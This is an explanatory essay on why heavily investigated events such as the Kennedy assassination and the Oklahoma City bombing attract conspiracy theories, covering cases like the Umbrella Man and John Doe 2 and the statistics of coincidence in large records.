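# Why heavily investigated events attract conspiracy theories

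## Conspiracy theories, official accounts and unexplained details

A conspiracy theory explains an event by the actions of a small group of people working in secret. Assassinations and terrorist attacks attract such theories, and they are also the events that governments investigate at greatest length. Believers usually argue from details in the record, such as a bystander who behaved oddly or an early news report that nobody followed up. They set these details against the official account, which is the investigating bodies' explanation. After President John F. Kennedy was assassinated in Dallas on November 22, 1963, the Warren Commission gave the official account, concluding that Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy and acted alone.

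An anomaly is a detail that looks strange to the person examining the record, whatever its cause. One of the best-known anomalies in the Kennedy case was a man with an umbrella.

### The Umbrella Man

Photographs of Kennedy's motorcade show a man beside the road with an open black umbrella at about the moment of the shots. It had rained the night before, but the day was sunny and nobody around him had an umbrella up. Josiah Thompson, a philosophy professor studying the assassination, published the observation, and other people supplied the theories. According to WBUR's *Errol Morris Marks The Anniversary Of The JFK Assassination* (2011), one enthusiast wrote a book trying to prove that the man was the shooter. In the two main versions, according to an Associated Press report by Gentry (1978), he either fired a poison dart through the umbrella or signalled to someone else who had a rifle.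 Robert Cutler, a critic of the official account, drew a diagram of umbrellas with rocket and dart attachments.

The man stayed anonymous for almost fifteen years. In July 1978 a House committee reinvestigating the assassination gave pictures of him to the newspapers and asked the public for help. He was Louie Steven Witt, a warehouse manager who had worked for a Dallas insurance company in 1963. The transcript, *Testimony of Louie Steven Witt* (1978), records that he recognized himself in the paper and kept quiet, that a friend went to the press, that reporters turned up at his workplace, and that he went to Washington because the committee subpoenaed him. Retellings often say instead that he came forward.

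Witt explained that someone at work had told him over coffee that umbrellas were a "sore spot" with the Kennedy family. He was a conservative and thought little of liberal politicians, so he took an umbrella on his usual lunchtime walk to heckle the president. The sore spot went back to Kennedy's father, Joseph, who as ambassador in London had supported Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler and who often carried an umbrella. Witt knew this history only vaguely. When a congressman asked whether he had been alluding to appeasement, he replied, "Not the appeasement thing"; he just understood that umbrellas annoyed the Kennedys. He said he was walking toward the street and struggling to open the umbrella when he heard what sounded like firecrackers. The umbrella blocked his view of the car, and he sat down once he realized that something terrible had happened.

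The committee's chairman, Louis Stokes, had a staff member open the umbrella in the hearing room because he expected people to speculate about a dart gun if it stayed closed. It flipped inside out, and Stokes said, "I guess there is no gun in it."

Protesting with an umbrella had a history, though it sounds like something a man might invent under pressure. Steven Novella quotes a historical account of such protests in The NESS's *Anomaly Hunting and the Umbrella Man* (2014). Chamberlain's opponents displayed umbrellas wherever he traveled, and Americans on the far right took up the gesture in the 1950s and 1960s against leaders they accused of appeasing the country's enemies. As vice president, Richard Nixon would not let his aides bring umbrellas when they met him at the airport because he feared being photographed with them. Anyone who knew about these protests could therefore have seen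 an innocent explanation from the start.

Witt's explanation also leaves some details unresolved. He conceded that he could have brought the wrong umbrella to Washington, since he owned several and his had stood for years on an office rack where colleagues could borrow it. His memory of where other people had been did not match the photographs. On the opinion site OpEdNews, the journalist Russ Baker objected that Witt never proved he was the man in the pictures, and suggested that the Chamberlain story was a fabrication. The identification does depend heavily on Witt's word, but he plainly did not want the role, and a man with a cover story to plant would more likely have answered the appeal himself. There is little evidence for the dart and signal theories beyond the photographs that prompted them.

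The hearing left another anomaly unresolved. The pictures show a second man beside Witt on the curb, and some critics held that he was a Cuban talking on a two-way radio. Congressman Walter Fauntroy asked Witt for anything that might help the committee find the man. Witt could not recall looking directly at him. He thought he would have noticed a radio, since the walkie-talkies of the time were bigger than a person's hand, but he would not swear to it.

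Thompson believed Witt, although he disputed the official account. Smithsonian magazine's *Errol Morris* describes him as a professor turned private detective whose book, *Six Seconds in Dallas*, argued that there must have been at least one more gunman. In a short film that Errol Morris made in 2011, Thompson called Witt's story "just wacky enough" to be true. That is a weak reason to believe it, but his more general point was better. He said that you can "never on your own think up all the non-sinister ..." for a fact that seems to allow only a sinister one. According to Turn Me On Dead Man's *The Umbrella Man*, a blog post that transcribes these remarks, he also advised anyone with such a fact to "forget it." That goes too far as a rule for investigators, since the committee learned who Witt was only by pursuing the question.

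Suspicion of the Umbrella Man continued after the testimony. Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, released in 1991, thirteen years after the hearing, shows him pumping his umbrella in view of a gunman. In his commentary on the film, which Turn Me On Dead Man also transcribes, Stone allowed that a critic might prove him wrong on a few points out of 140 or so, but asked about all the others. He argued that so many weird things had happened that the odds against a lone killer were a million to one. This is a serious argument, whatever one makes of the number, and explaining one umbrella cannot answer it. It depends on what a person may infer from an unexplained detail, and on whether a hundred such details support a stronger inference than one.

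### What the label means

The philosopher Brian Keeley's *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999) defines a conspiracy theory as a proposed explanation of a historical event that gives a significant causal role to a relatively small group of people acting in secret. The conspirators need not be all-powerful. In Keeley's view, they hide because they are not, and other people would obstruct them if they acted openly. One person acting alone does not count as a conspiracy. An explanation can meet this definition whether it is true or false.

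By this definition, an official account can itself be a conspiracy theory. In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The government's case was that Timothy McVeigh and two associates had planned the attack in secret, which is a conspiracy. The official account of September 11, 2001 also involves a conspiracy, by al-Qaeda. People who dispute these accounts mostly propose a different conspiracy. The Kennedy case is unusual because the Warren Commission's account has no conspirators.

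In everyday speech, people often reserve the term "conspiracy theory" for ideas they have already rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives "It's just a conspiracy theory!" as the typical usage. In July 2019, Wikipedia's entry included this rejection in its definition, which required that "other explanations are more probable." By that standard, explaining Watergate as a conspiracy is not a conspiracy theory, because the conspiracy happened. The philosopher David Coady proposed a third meaning, an explanation that conflicts with the official one at a given time. Under this definition, a theory could lose the label if officials later accepted it.

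If the loaded definition limits the term to improbable explanations, then "conspiracy theories are improbable" is true by definition and gives no evidence about the Kennedy assassination or the Oklahoma City bombing. The neutral definition also has a problem, because it counts any explanation of a surprise party as a conspiracy theory. It may need an extra condition, such as that the plotters' aims be nefarious.

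The dispute over how to define "conspiracy theory" reflects a deeper disagreement about whether being one should in itself make a theory less credible. Generalists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, think it should. They follow Karl Popper, who accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended. Particularists such as Charles Pigden reply that each theory has to be judged on its own evidence. Both camps can accept the neutral definition, since a generalist can adopt it and still argue that most of the theories it covers are false.

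Keeley tried to identify bad conspiracy theories by their features. The ones he had in mind oppose an official account, attribute wicked intentions to the plotters, link seemingly unrelated events, concern well-guarded secrets, and rely above all on details that do not fit. He then pointed out that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials got around a congressional ban on funding Nicaraguan rebels, have all these features. Both conspiracies were real, so such a checklist cannot separate true theories from false ones.

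### Errant data

Keeley called the details that do not fit "errant data" and divided them into two classes. Unaccounted-for data are compatible with the official account, but the account does not explain them. His example from Oklahoma City is early news reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms, a federal agency with an office in the building, had been warned of the bombing. The agency strongly denied it, but nobody explained where the reports had come from. Contradictory data would conflict with the official account if they were true. Keeley's example is that a state trooper stopped McVeigh about sixty miles from the city, making his getaway in a car without license plates. That seems hard to reconcile with a ringleader capable of planning and carrying out such an attack.

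The second example, driving without plates, is less clear-cut than the first. It contradicts the official account only if we assume that a man who can build a large bomb does not make stupid mistakes afterward. Without that assumption, the missing plates are merely puzzling. In many of the details that people present as contradictions, the official account likewise conflicts with someone's idea of how a bomber or a bystander would naturally behave.

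The umbrella did not contradict the Warren Commission's account, because Oswald could have fired every shot whether or not a man was holding an umbrella by the roadside. A signal from the man to a gunman would have contradicted it, but no photograph showed that he was signalling to one. People who found the umbrella suspicious tended to treat the picture of the man and the claim that he was signalling as one piece of evidence, although only the picture was in the record.

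Errant data and anomalies overlap but are not the same. A reader can tell whether a detail is errant by checking what the official account covers, whereas calling it an anomaly depends on the observer's judgment. Novella complains that people who hunt for anomalies have no fixed criterion beyond "it seems weird to me," so almost anything can qualify. A detail can also remain strange after it stops being errant. For example, Witt's testimony explains the umbrella to anyone who accepts it, but his use of it is still very odd.

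Scientists also investigate errant data, sometimes with great success. Keeley objects to the idea that the mere existence of such data counts heavily against a theory.

### Apophenia

Apophenia, a term from psychiatry, means seeing meaningful connections between unrelated things. Klaus Conrad coined it in 1958, in a book on the early stages of schizophrenia, to describe an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that came with a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. Conrad distinguished this from hallucination because his patients perceived real things and then over-interpreted them, always with reference to themselves. They thought strangers were following them, talking about them, or listening in.

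That distinction helps to explain how the word spread beyond the clinic. If the perception is sound and only the connection is wrong, healthy people make a similar error all the time. Gamblers find runs in roulette numbers, and people everywhere see a face in the moon. Later writers kept Conrad's idea of unwarranted connection but dropped the illness and the overwhelming sense of personal significance. In this wider sense, apophenia is an ordinary tendency that varies from person to person. Using the word for someone's theory about Dallas implies no diagnosis, and the people who suspected the Umbrella Man did not think he was signalling to them.

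The word "apophenia" applies only when things are unrelated, so a critic has to show this first. In 1970 nobody could properly have called suspicion of the man with the umbrella apophenia, because nobody knew who he was or what he was doing.

### Why people believe, and whether they should

Arguments about conspiracy theories often shift between the question of why people form them and the question of whether the evidence justifies a given theory. The first is a matter for psychologists and sociologists. Keeley said explicitly that his essay dealt with the second. He also distinguished whether a theory is justified from whether it is true, since a person can believe something true without good grounds.

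Explaining why people believe a conspiracy theory does not settle whether it is true. Even if people suspected the man with the umbrella because they habitually saw intention everywhere, he might still have been an accomplice, and only evidence about him could show whether he was. The House committee seems to have understood this. Gentry calls the Umbrella Man theory the oddest of all those before the committee, but reports that the members would not dismiss it out of hand, because many apparently wild spy stories had turned out to be true. That was a good reason to look for the man, but not to believe, before anyone had found him, that he had fired a dart.

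## How an investigation multiplies the details that can look suspicious

Nobody would have wondered about Witt's umbrella if Kennedy had passed it unharmed. After the shooting, investigators had to treat everyone nearby and every photograph as a possible source of evidence. They recorded as much as they could because they did not know at the start what would matter. Most of what they recorded was ordinary behavior, and people often do things that look odd once someone asks why.

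### What investigators write down

The Warren Commission took testimony from 552 witnesses and published 26 volumes of hearings, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. Its main report (1964) runs to 888 pages and includes an appendix on "speculations and rumors" that were already going around. One rumor grew out of the remains of a chicken lunch, a detail nobody would have recorded on any other day. Someone had left them on the sixth floor of the Texas School Book Depository, from which Oswald fired, and the rumor was that an accomplice had hidden there overnight and eaten the chicken. According to Time's *The Warren Commission Report*, the commission found that an employee named Bonnie Ray Williams ate it shortly after noon and then went to the fifth floor.

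The Oklahoma City bombing left an even larger record. The FBI conducted more than 35,000 interviews, according to the Oklahoma County Grand Jury's *Final Report of the Grand Jury* (1998). According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *An Investigation of the Belated Production of Documents* (2002), prosecutors opened their files to the defense, including more than 27,000 reports by investigators and 13,000 pieces of physical evidence, and the records from hotels, motels and phone companies ran to millions of pages. The grand jury was a separate local inquiry that citizens had petitioned for because they doubted the official account. It spent eighteen months on the theories and heard 117 witnesses, so readers can often trace a suspicious detail to its source.

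For example, after the explosion the authorities put out a bulletin for a brown pickup truck that had sped away from the area. The driver was a woman who worked nearby. Shortly before nine o'clock she had received a call that one of her children was ill at school, and she had left the parking lot fast. Parents rush off for this reason every day, but her departure looked suspicious because it came minutes before the bomb went off.

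Some people reported seeing the sheriff's bomb squad truck downtown early that morning, and they were probably right. The driver had collected it at seven for a training session and stopped at the courthouse to finish a work schedule. Reports of more explosives in the wreckage also had a basis. Searchers found an inert missile that the Customs Service was keeping for an investigation, and a federal agent's desk ornament that looked like a bundle of dynamite with a clock attached. In these cases the witnesses saw something real, but they or others misinterpreted it.

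### McVeigh's mistakes and the reports of a warning

Keeley describes a popular alternative account of the bombing in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms (ATF) was watching, or even steering, a group of right-wing plotters. The ATF hoped a last-minute arrest would repair its image after its disastrous raid on a religious sect's compound near Waco, Texas, two years earlier. The agents lost track of the group and, after the bomb went off, blamed McVeigh, who had helped build it without knowing the full plan. Keeley does not think this account absurd, because undercover agents had encouraged crimes before and police agencies had covered up their own incompetence.

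Much of the case for this account rested on McVeigh's behavior. Jim Keith, a writer on conspiracies whom Keeley quotes, listed eleven "striking incongruities." McVeigh reportedly had false identification, yet he gave his real name at a motel in Junction City, Kansas, just before the bombing. The list also included the missing license plates and the fact that McVeigh let the state trooper who stopped him walk up to the car, though he had a loaded pistol under his jacket. After his arrest, he gave his address as a property belonging to the brother of his accomplice, Terry Nichols. Each time, Keith argued that a guilty man would have acted differently.

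Keith could find eleven such items partly because investigators had reconstructed months of McVeigh's life. They traced 685 calls on a prepaid phone card he shared with Nichols and found that he had registered at ten motels. Anyone who makes that many decisions will make some foolish ones. Keith's list also leaves out McVeigh's precautions. The Oklahoma County Grand Jury reported that the phone card and the truck rental were both in false names. The missing plates suggest he was careless about his escape, but they do little to explain why the FBI found explosive residue on his clothes.

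People supported the early reports of a warning to the ATF by saying that none of its employees were in the building. Keeley repeated this as fact in 1999, a few months after the grand jury had concluded that it was false. Four ATF employees testified that they had been in the building that morning, and photographs and other testimony convinced the jurors that five were inside when the bomb exploded. In the same essay, Keeley argued that even the best theory should not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

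The jurors also looked into several telephone calls that people found suspicious.

| Call | Why it seemed suspicious | What the grand jury found |
|---|---|---|
| April 12, from a pay phone to the emergency number | It was about a bomb, and the dispatcher felt the caller knew of a coming attack | The caller lived in a home for mentally disabled people, and the tape contained nothing specific |
| April 14, to the fire chief | The caller warned of something that might happen the next day | The warning was vague, and such calls were not unusual |
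| April 15, to an answering service used by the Secret Service | The caller spoke of a possible terrorist attempt | The caller described it as a hunch after a night spent thinking about it |
| April 17, to an Army research institute in Washington | A man who claimed to represent Oklahoma's governor asked how to treat blast victims | The jurors could not find out who had called |
| April 19, to the Justice Department | The caller said the building had blown up, supposedly 38 minutes before it did | The employee who took the call worked out from a package delivery that it came after the bombing |
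| April 27, to the family of Michael Fortier, McVeigh's other associate | It came from a number previously assigned to a man named Hardin | The phone company had given the number to the FBI's command post |

The fourth call is still unexplained. The people who dealt with it did not remember any specific mention of a bombing in Oklahoma City, but its timing looks suspicious. To judge how much it matters, we would need to know how many odd calls such offices get in a normal week, and nobody has a reason to count them. The last call is an anomaly only because of the investigation, since the FBI was using the line.

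### John Doe 2

The best-known anomaly in the case was a possible accomplice called "John Doe 2." McVeigh's truck came from Elliott's Body Shop in Junction City. Thomas Kessinger, who worked there, was on a break in the office when the customer picked it up on Monday, April 17, and he told the FBI that two men had come in. The FBI released sketches of both. "John Doe 1" turned out to be McVeigh, but a nationwide hunt for the second man never turned up an accomplice.

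The FBI came to suspect that Kessinger had combined two visits. He had described the second man as wearing a black T-shirt and a blue and white cap, with the edge of a tattoo showing on his upper left arm. Todd Bunting, an Army private, had been in the shop on Tuesday in a black T-shirt and a Carolina Panthers cap, and had a tattoo on his upper left arm. The friend with him looked like the sketch of John Doe 1. In an account The Spokesman-Review carried in June 1995, Bunting's wife said agents had told her husband that they thought he was John Doe 2, that they were sure he had nothing to do with the bombing, and that the witness might have gotten confused. A Macmillan psychology textbook now uses the case to illustrate memory misattribution, in which someone attaches a real memory to the wrong occasion.

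Kessinger eventually agreed. At a hearing in February 1997, he testified that he had realized his mistake the previous November. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Reporter's Transcript (Hearing on Motions to Suppress Eyewitness Identification)* (2019) also shows how other errors got into his evidence. He had told agents that the first man wore camouflage, but by 1997 he no longer knew what the man had worn. He explained that 90 percent of the shop's customers wore camouflage or khaki, so he said those words more readily. He also testified that he had avoided all news of the bombing for about a month, "without exception." McVeigh's lawyer then reminded him that he had called the FBI on May 2 about a driver's license he had seen on television that looked like John Doe 2's. Kessinger admitted he had been mistaken about that too.

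Kessinger's unreliability is a problem for both sides. He put Bunting in the shop on the wrong day in 1995, so he could also have been wrong when he changed his mind, more than a year after newspapers had reported the Bunting explanation. The government also wavered. Clay and Parker (1996), in *John Doe 2 Still Sought, Letter Says Prosecutors Doubt*, reported that the lead prosecutor had told defense lawyers that spring that he was "confident" John Doe 2 was not Bunting. Anyone who followed the case closely had good reason to ask what had changed.

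Even so, the Bunting explanation is probably right. The shirt, cap, tattoo and friend closely match Bunting, who was in the shop a day later. A security camera in a restaurant a mile away also filmed McVeigh, apparently alone, about twenty minutes before the truck was picked up. The Oklahoma County Grand Jury called Bunting the "most likely" identity but said it could not settle the question.

By then many other people had reported seeing John Doe 2. About 26 witnesses told the jurors that they had seen him, or had seen McVeigh with him. Their descriptions ranged from 5 feet 3 to 6 feet 3, from 140 to 210 pounds, and from a crew cut to shoulder-length hair. These witnesses came forward after television had shown the sketches or pictures of McVeigh leaving the jail. The FBI spent over a million hours on John Doe 2 and a supposed Middle Eastern connection, out of more than two million for the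 whole investigation.

The FBI also collected confusing sightings when it went looking for witnesses. Two people told agents early on that they had seen a Ryder rental truck at Geary Lake, near Junction City, on the morning before the bombing. On May 2, after news coverage of the lake, the FBI sensibly set up a roadblock there to find other witnesses. Many drivers remembered trucks, but some had a trailer or were the wrong size, and other witnesses reported a truck at the lake before McVeigh had rented his. These contradictory reports helped raise the question of whether the bombers had used more than one truck.

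### Lost documents and clerical slips

Investigators also make mistakes with documents. In May 2001, a week before McVeigh's scheduled execution, the government admitted that there were more than 700 documents it had failed to give his lawyers. Further searches brought the total to 1,033, about 4 percent of the number of investigative reports the defense had received on time. McVeigh's lawyers accused the government of hiding evidence, and the attorney general postponed the execution.

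The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 200 people and blamed human error. Each FBI field office had numbered its own documents, so the central task force could not tell from the numbers whether one was missing. Some agents had held back reports they thought were irrelevant. The task force had misfiled or lost others, which the inspectors thought was inevitable given how much paper was coming in. The inspectors also investigated eight documents that the defense considered especially important and found no sign that anyone had withheld them on purpose.

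That explanation is plausible, but the inspectors worked for the same department as the FBI, and they could not check everything. In late 2000 the FBI's archivist had allowed field offices to destroy certain copies of documents from the case. Thirteen offices did so, but only one reported following his guidelines. The inspectors thought most of the destroyed papers had probably been duplicates but said this was hard to verify. An office in South Carolina could not find eleven volumes of its files. Either a cover-up or ordinary carelessness in an organization with 56 field offices could leave gaps like these.

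A record this large contains many smaller slips. The cover of the transcript of Kessinger's testimony dates the hearing to 1977, eighteen years before the bombing. Bunting's friend is "Hartig" in the transcript and "Hertig" in the grand jury's report. The grand jury wrote that investigators had examined over 2.7 million motel records, but the head of the investigation said that agents had collected 13.2 million, according to The Kansas City Star's *Oklahoma City Bombing Not A Conspiracy FBI Says* (1998). Both figures may be right, since collecting a record is different from examining it, but a suspicious reader could still ask what happened to the other ten million.

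Journalists add errors of their own. CBS News' *Bombing Conspiracy Discounted* reported that the grand jury had found that nobody besides McVeigh and Nichols was involved, but it also quoted the jurors saying they could not rule out the involvement of others. Someone who remembered only the first claim might later mistake the jurors' actual words for an admission.

### Release and redaction

Publishing a record lets many more people search it, and when officials black out parts of it, readers wonder what is underneath. In March 2025 the government released more than 80,000 pages of formerly classified Kennedy files in under 24 hours, according to the National Archives (2025). For the next eight days they were the most downloaded files on any federal website. KSL's *On Trump's orders, thousands of JFK assassination documents newly public* counted 63,400 pages in 2,182 files by 10:30 on the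 first evening. At two minutes a page and eight hours a day, one person would need about 330 working days to read the 80,000 pages, and a century to read the full collection of over six million.

One of the newly released files was a memo that researchers had wanted for years because Oswald had visited the Soviet and Cuban embassies in Mexico City. Good Morning America's *Government releases thousands of declassified pages related to JFK assassination* (2025) reported that the memo was mostly a list of telephone numbers the American government had tapped and did not mention Oswald by name. The government had a reason to keep the memo secret that was unrelated to who shot Kennedy. Nobody outside the government could have known this while the pages were blacked out, so it was reasonable to want to see them.

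Even the number of documents that still had redactions was uncertain. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Featured 2025 JFK Records Releases* (2025) compared two official figures from before the 2025 release, 3,886 and 3,648, and suggested that the lower one might be a couple of hundred too low. The foundation, which runs a database of the assassination records, treated the difference as a bookkeeping problem, but it could easily be described as more than two hundred missing documents.

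### What thousands of readers find

Few people will read 80,000 pages, but thousands may each read some of them. Suppose a thousand people read eighty pages each and post only the strangest thing they find. The public then sees a thousand strange details and almost none of the dull material around them. Other users repeat the most striking of these, which narrows the selection further. Even if everyone involved is honest and careful, the result will give a false impression of the whole record.

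Crowds also search before there is any official record. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users went through photographs of spectators, looking for people with suspicious bags. Some accused a missing college student who had nothing to do with the attack, and the site later apologized to his family. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025, people online wrongly named a retired banker in Toronto as the killer. Others studied video of the event and decided that men standing near Kirk had been making hand signals, much as earlier enthusiasts had decided that Witt was signaling with his umbrella.

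The files on Jeffrey Epstein, which the Justice Department released in large batches in late 2025 and early 2026, are a harder case because the crimes were real. Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution, and a jury convicted his associate Ghislaine Maxwell of sex trafficking in 2021. People reading his correspondence had good reason to look for more. But some treated ordinary food words as code, or assumed that a redaction hid a powerful man's name, although officials were also redacting the names of victims. Epstein's crimes make it more plausible that other people were involved, but they do not show that the word "pizza" in an email was code.

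### Whether scrutiny itself breeds theories

In NeuroLogica Blog's *More 9-11 Anomaly Hunting* (2014), Novella argues that the details of any complex event form a large data set, which will contain apparent anomalies by chance alone. This is a good argument about anomalies, though he gives no counts. He also comes close to concluding that investigations cause conspiracy theories, but that would require showing that more anomalies produce more belief.

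Heavily investigated events differ from others in several ways, so comparing famous events with obscure ones cannot separate the effect of investigation from other influences. The murder of a president would attract theories even if the police file were thin. Heavily investigated events also tend to involve secret agencies, which many people already distrust. Theories can prompt investigations, too. Citizens who doubted the official account petitioned for the Oklahoma grand jury, and a House committee looked for the Umbrella Man because people had built theories around him.

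Too little information can also encourage rumor. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) that the amount of rumor depends on how important a subject is to people multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence about it is, so there should be no rumor if either is zero. On this view, a good investigation should reduce rumor by removing ambiguity. The Warren Commission similarly complained that evidence had come out piece by piece before it finished its work, sometimes distorted and often out of context, and that this had given people a basis for new speculation.

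A fair test would compare events of similar size and secrecy that received different amounts of investigation, counting the anomalies alleged in each and how many of them investigators cleared up. In Oklahoma City, investigators found the driver of the brown pickup and established that ATF employees had been in the building. They also lifted over a thousand fingerprints they could not match to anyone. Charles Key, a former state legislator who had pushed for the grand jury, told CBS News that its report had "huge gaping holes," citing the fingerprints. These prints became a mystery because the FBI had collected them, though any busy place is covered with prints from people who have done nothing wrong.

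## Why a large record must contain striking coincidences

Investigators who collect more details will collect more odd ones, even if nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a record contains N details, and each has a probability p of looking odd for some innocent reason. The expected number of odd-looking details is then Np. If the details are also independent, so that one looking odd doesn't change the chance that others do, the chance that none looks odd is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

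If one innocent detail in a thousand looks odd, a police file with 50 innocent details has only about a 5 percent chance of containing an odd one. A record with 10,000 should contain about ten, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. On these assumptions, finding ten odd details in the larger record is normal.

Many suspicious coincidences are matches between two details, such as two strangers who once worked for the same company, or a phone call a few minutes before an explosion. A record of N details contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each detail can pair with N − 1 others and N(N − 1) counts every pair twice. The large record has 200 times as many details as the small one but about 40,000 times as many pairs.

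| | 50 details | 10,000 details |
|---|---|---|
| Expected odd details, at 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one odd detail | about 5% | over 99.99% |
| Number of pairs | 1,225 | 49,995,000 |
| Expected striking matches, at 1 pair in a million | about 0.001 | about 50 |

Doubling the size of a record doubles the expected number of odd details but roughly quadruples the expected number of matches between them. Readers notice a match when one detail reminds them of another, not by comparing all 50 million pairs, so most matches go unseen in a file that only a few detectives read. Thousands of readers who each remember different parts of the record will find many more.

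### Birthdays and near matches

The birthday problem is the best-known example of counting pairs. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above 50 percent, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any pair could match. This surprises most people, perhaps because they imagine someone sharing their own birthday, which would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller extended the problem to other kinds of coincidence in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989). If there are c equally likely categories, any given pair matches with probability 1/c. Among n items there are roughly n²/2 pairs, so the chance of no match is roughly e^(−n²/2c). That chance falls to one half when n is about 1.2 times the square root of c, a rule Diaconis also gave in a lecture described in *Persi Diaconis on coincidence* (2013). With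 365 possible birthdays, the rule gives 23 people. With the 10,000 possible four-digit endings of a phone number, about 120 random numbers give an even chance that two share an ending.

Accepting near matches makes coincidences much easier to find. If birthdays up to k days apart count as a match, it is roughly as if there were only 365/(2k + 1) possible birthdays, according to DasGupta (2005), who credits this approximation to Diaconis and Mosteller. Fourteen people are then enough for an even chance of two birthdays no more than a day apart, and 23 people have an 89 percent chance. The mathematics column *birthday surprises* (2005) puts the chance of two birthdays within a week of each other at about 60 percent among seven people, and within 30 days at about 70 percent among four.

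The same arithmetic applies to an investigator's timeline. If events fall at random over the 1,440 minutes of a day, a timeline of about 45 events has an even chance of including two in the same minute. If events five minutes apart are close enough to seem suspicious, about 14 events are enough for an even chance. People who point to suspicious timing rarely say beforehand how close two events would have to be to count as suspicious.

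Matches among more items are less likely to occur by chance. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, a group needs 88 people for an even chance that three share a birthday, and 187 for four. Four independent records that agree exactly are therefore much more impressive than two that roughly agree.

### Where coincidences come from

Diaconis and Mosteller attributed most coincidences that lack an obvious cause to four sources: hidden causes, psychology, multiplicity and very large numbers. According to the historian Richard Carrier's summary of their paper, much scientific discovery depends on finding the hidden cause of a puzzling coincidence, so they did not dismiss all coincidences as meaningless.

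Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From Mere Coincidences to Meaningful Discoveries*, give two examples of coincidences that contributed to discoveries. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had symptoms like those of the patients in his ward, which helped him develop his theory of contagion. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that molecules were real because several different methods gave similar estimates of Avogadro's number, the number that links the scale of molecules to quantities people can weigh. All of Perrin's methods estimated the same quantity, so he had not searched thousands of unrelated quantities for two that agreed. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* treats a coincidence as a sign that some unknown cause may be at work. That is a good reason to look for a cause, though often there will be none.

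People notice and remember matches more than failures to match. Lincoln received at least eighty letters about plots to kidnap or kill him, according to Snopes' fact-checking article *linkin kennedy*, and nobody carried out those plots. People remember the warnings that came before Ford's Theatre because somebody did shoot him there.

Multiplicity is the number of comparisons that could each have produced a striking match. Two strangers on a train who discover that they attended the same school would have been just as surprised to share a birthday, an employer or a dentist, but they don't remark on the things they don't share. To judge how surprising their match is, we need the chance of finding at least one match among everything they might have compared.

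A large population also makes striking coincidences likely. Diaconis and Mosteller wrote that with "a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." They calculated that something that happens to one person in a million each day will happen 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, or close to 100,000 times a year.

A New Jersey woman once won the lottery twice within four months, and newspapers gave the odds as 1 in 17 trillion. *The Power of Coincidence* calls this figure technically correct but misleading. It is the chance that a particular person who bought one ticket for each of two particular drawings would win both. But the newspapers would have reported any double winner, and many people buy tickets every week. Diaconis and Mosteller cited Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, statisticians at Purdue University, who calculated that the chance of a double winner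 somewhere in the United States in a four-month period was better than 1 in 30.

### Choosing the test after seeing the data

People easily overlook how many possible matches there were because they usually decide what counts as a match after finding one. Scientists have the same problem. In many fields, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on random data has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one significant result.

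A researcher can have this problem after running only one test. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls it the garden of forking paths, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained it in "The Pyramid and the Garden," a post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Gelman's example is a study that found that women were more likely to wear red or pink when they were most fertile. The researchers could have counted only red shirts or only pink ones, defined the fertile period as days 6 to 15 of the menstrual cycle instead of days 7 to 14, or looked only at unmarried women. If they chose among these options after seeing the data, they could honestly report a single test despite having had many chances to find a pattern.

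Someone reading an investigation's files has far more freedom than these researchers did, because nobody has defined what counts as a suspicious detail. A bystander can look suspicious for running away or for staying oddly calm. Some of the clearest examples of what this freedom can produce come from material in which no plot could have created the pattern.

### Lincoln and Kennedy

Soon after Kennedy's death, people circulated a list of parallels between him and Abraham Lincoln. Both men won election to Congress in a year ending in 46 and to the presidency in a year ending in 60. An assassin shot each of them in the head on a Friday. Their successors were both Southerners named Johnson, born in 1808 and 1908.

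Snopes checked the list and found that some of it was false. Lincoln had no secretary named Kennedy, and John Wilkes Booth was born in 1838, not 1839, so his birth did not precede Oswald's by exactly a century. Troops found Booth in a barn, not a warehouse, so his escape from a theater was not the reverse of Oswald's. Other items are true but unremarkable. The two surnames have seven letters each, but presidents' surnames average 6.64 letters. The chance that two shootings fall on the same day of the week is one in seven.

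Some of the dates are also connected. Americans elect a president only every four years, so a politician who wins election to Congress in 1946 and the presidency within the next 24 years has only six presidential elections to choose from. If the two men were elected to Congress a century apart, the chance that they were also elected president a century apart is therefore closer to 1 in 6 than to 1 in 24. Multiplying the odds of these items as if they were unrelated makes the list look much more improbable than it is.

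John Leavy grew tired of seeing the list in Ann Landers's advice column. He and his colleagues found similar parallels between other presidents, and the magazine Skeptical Inquirer invited readers to do the same. Center for Inquiry's *Our 'Spooky Presidential Coincidences Contest' Winners* (1993) records what they sent in. Chris Fishel, a graduate student, produced lists for 21 pairs of presidents, each with at least six items. Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson had thirteen. Jefferson lost to John Adams and Jackson to John Quincy Adams, and each beat his opponent four years later. Both surnames also begin with J and end in "son."

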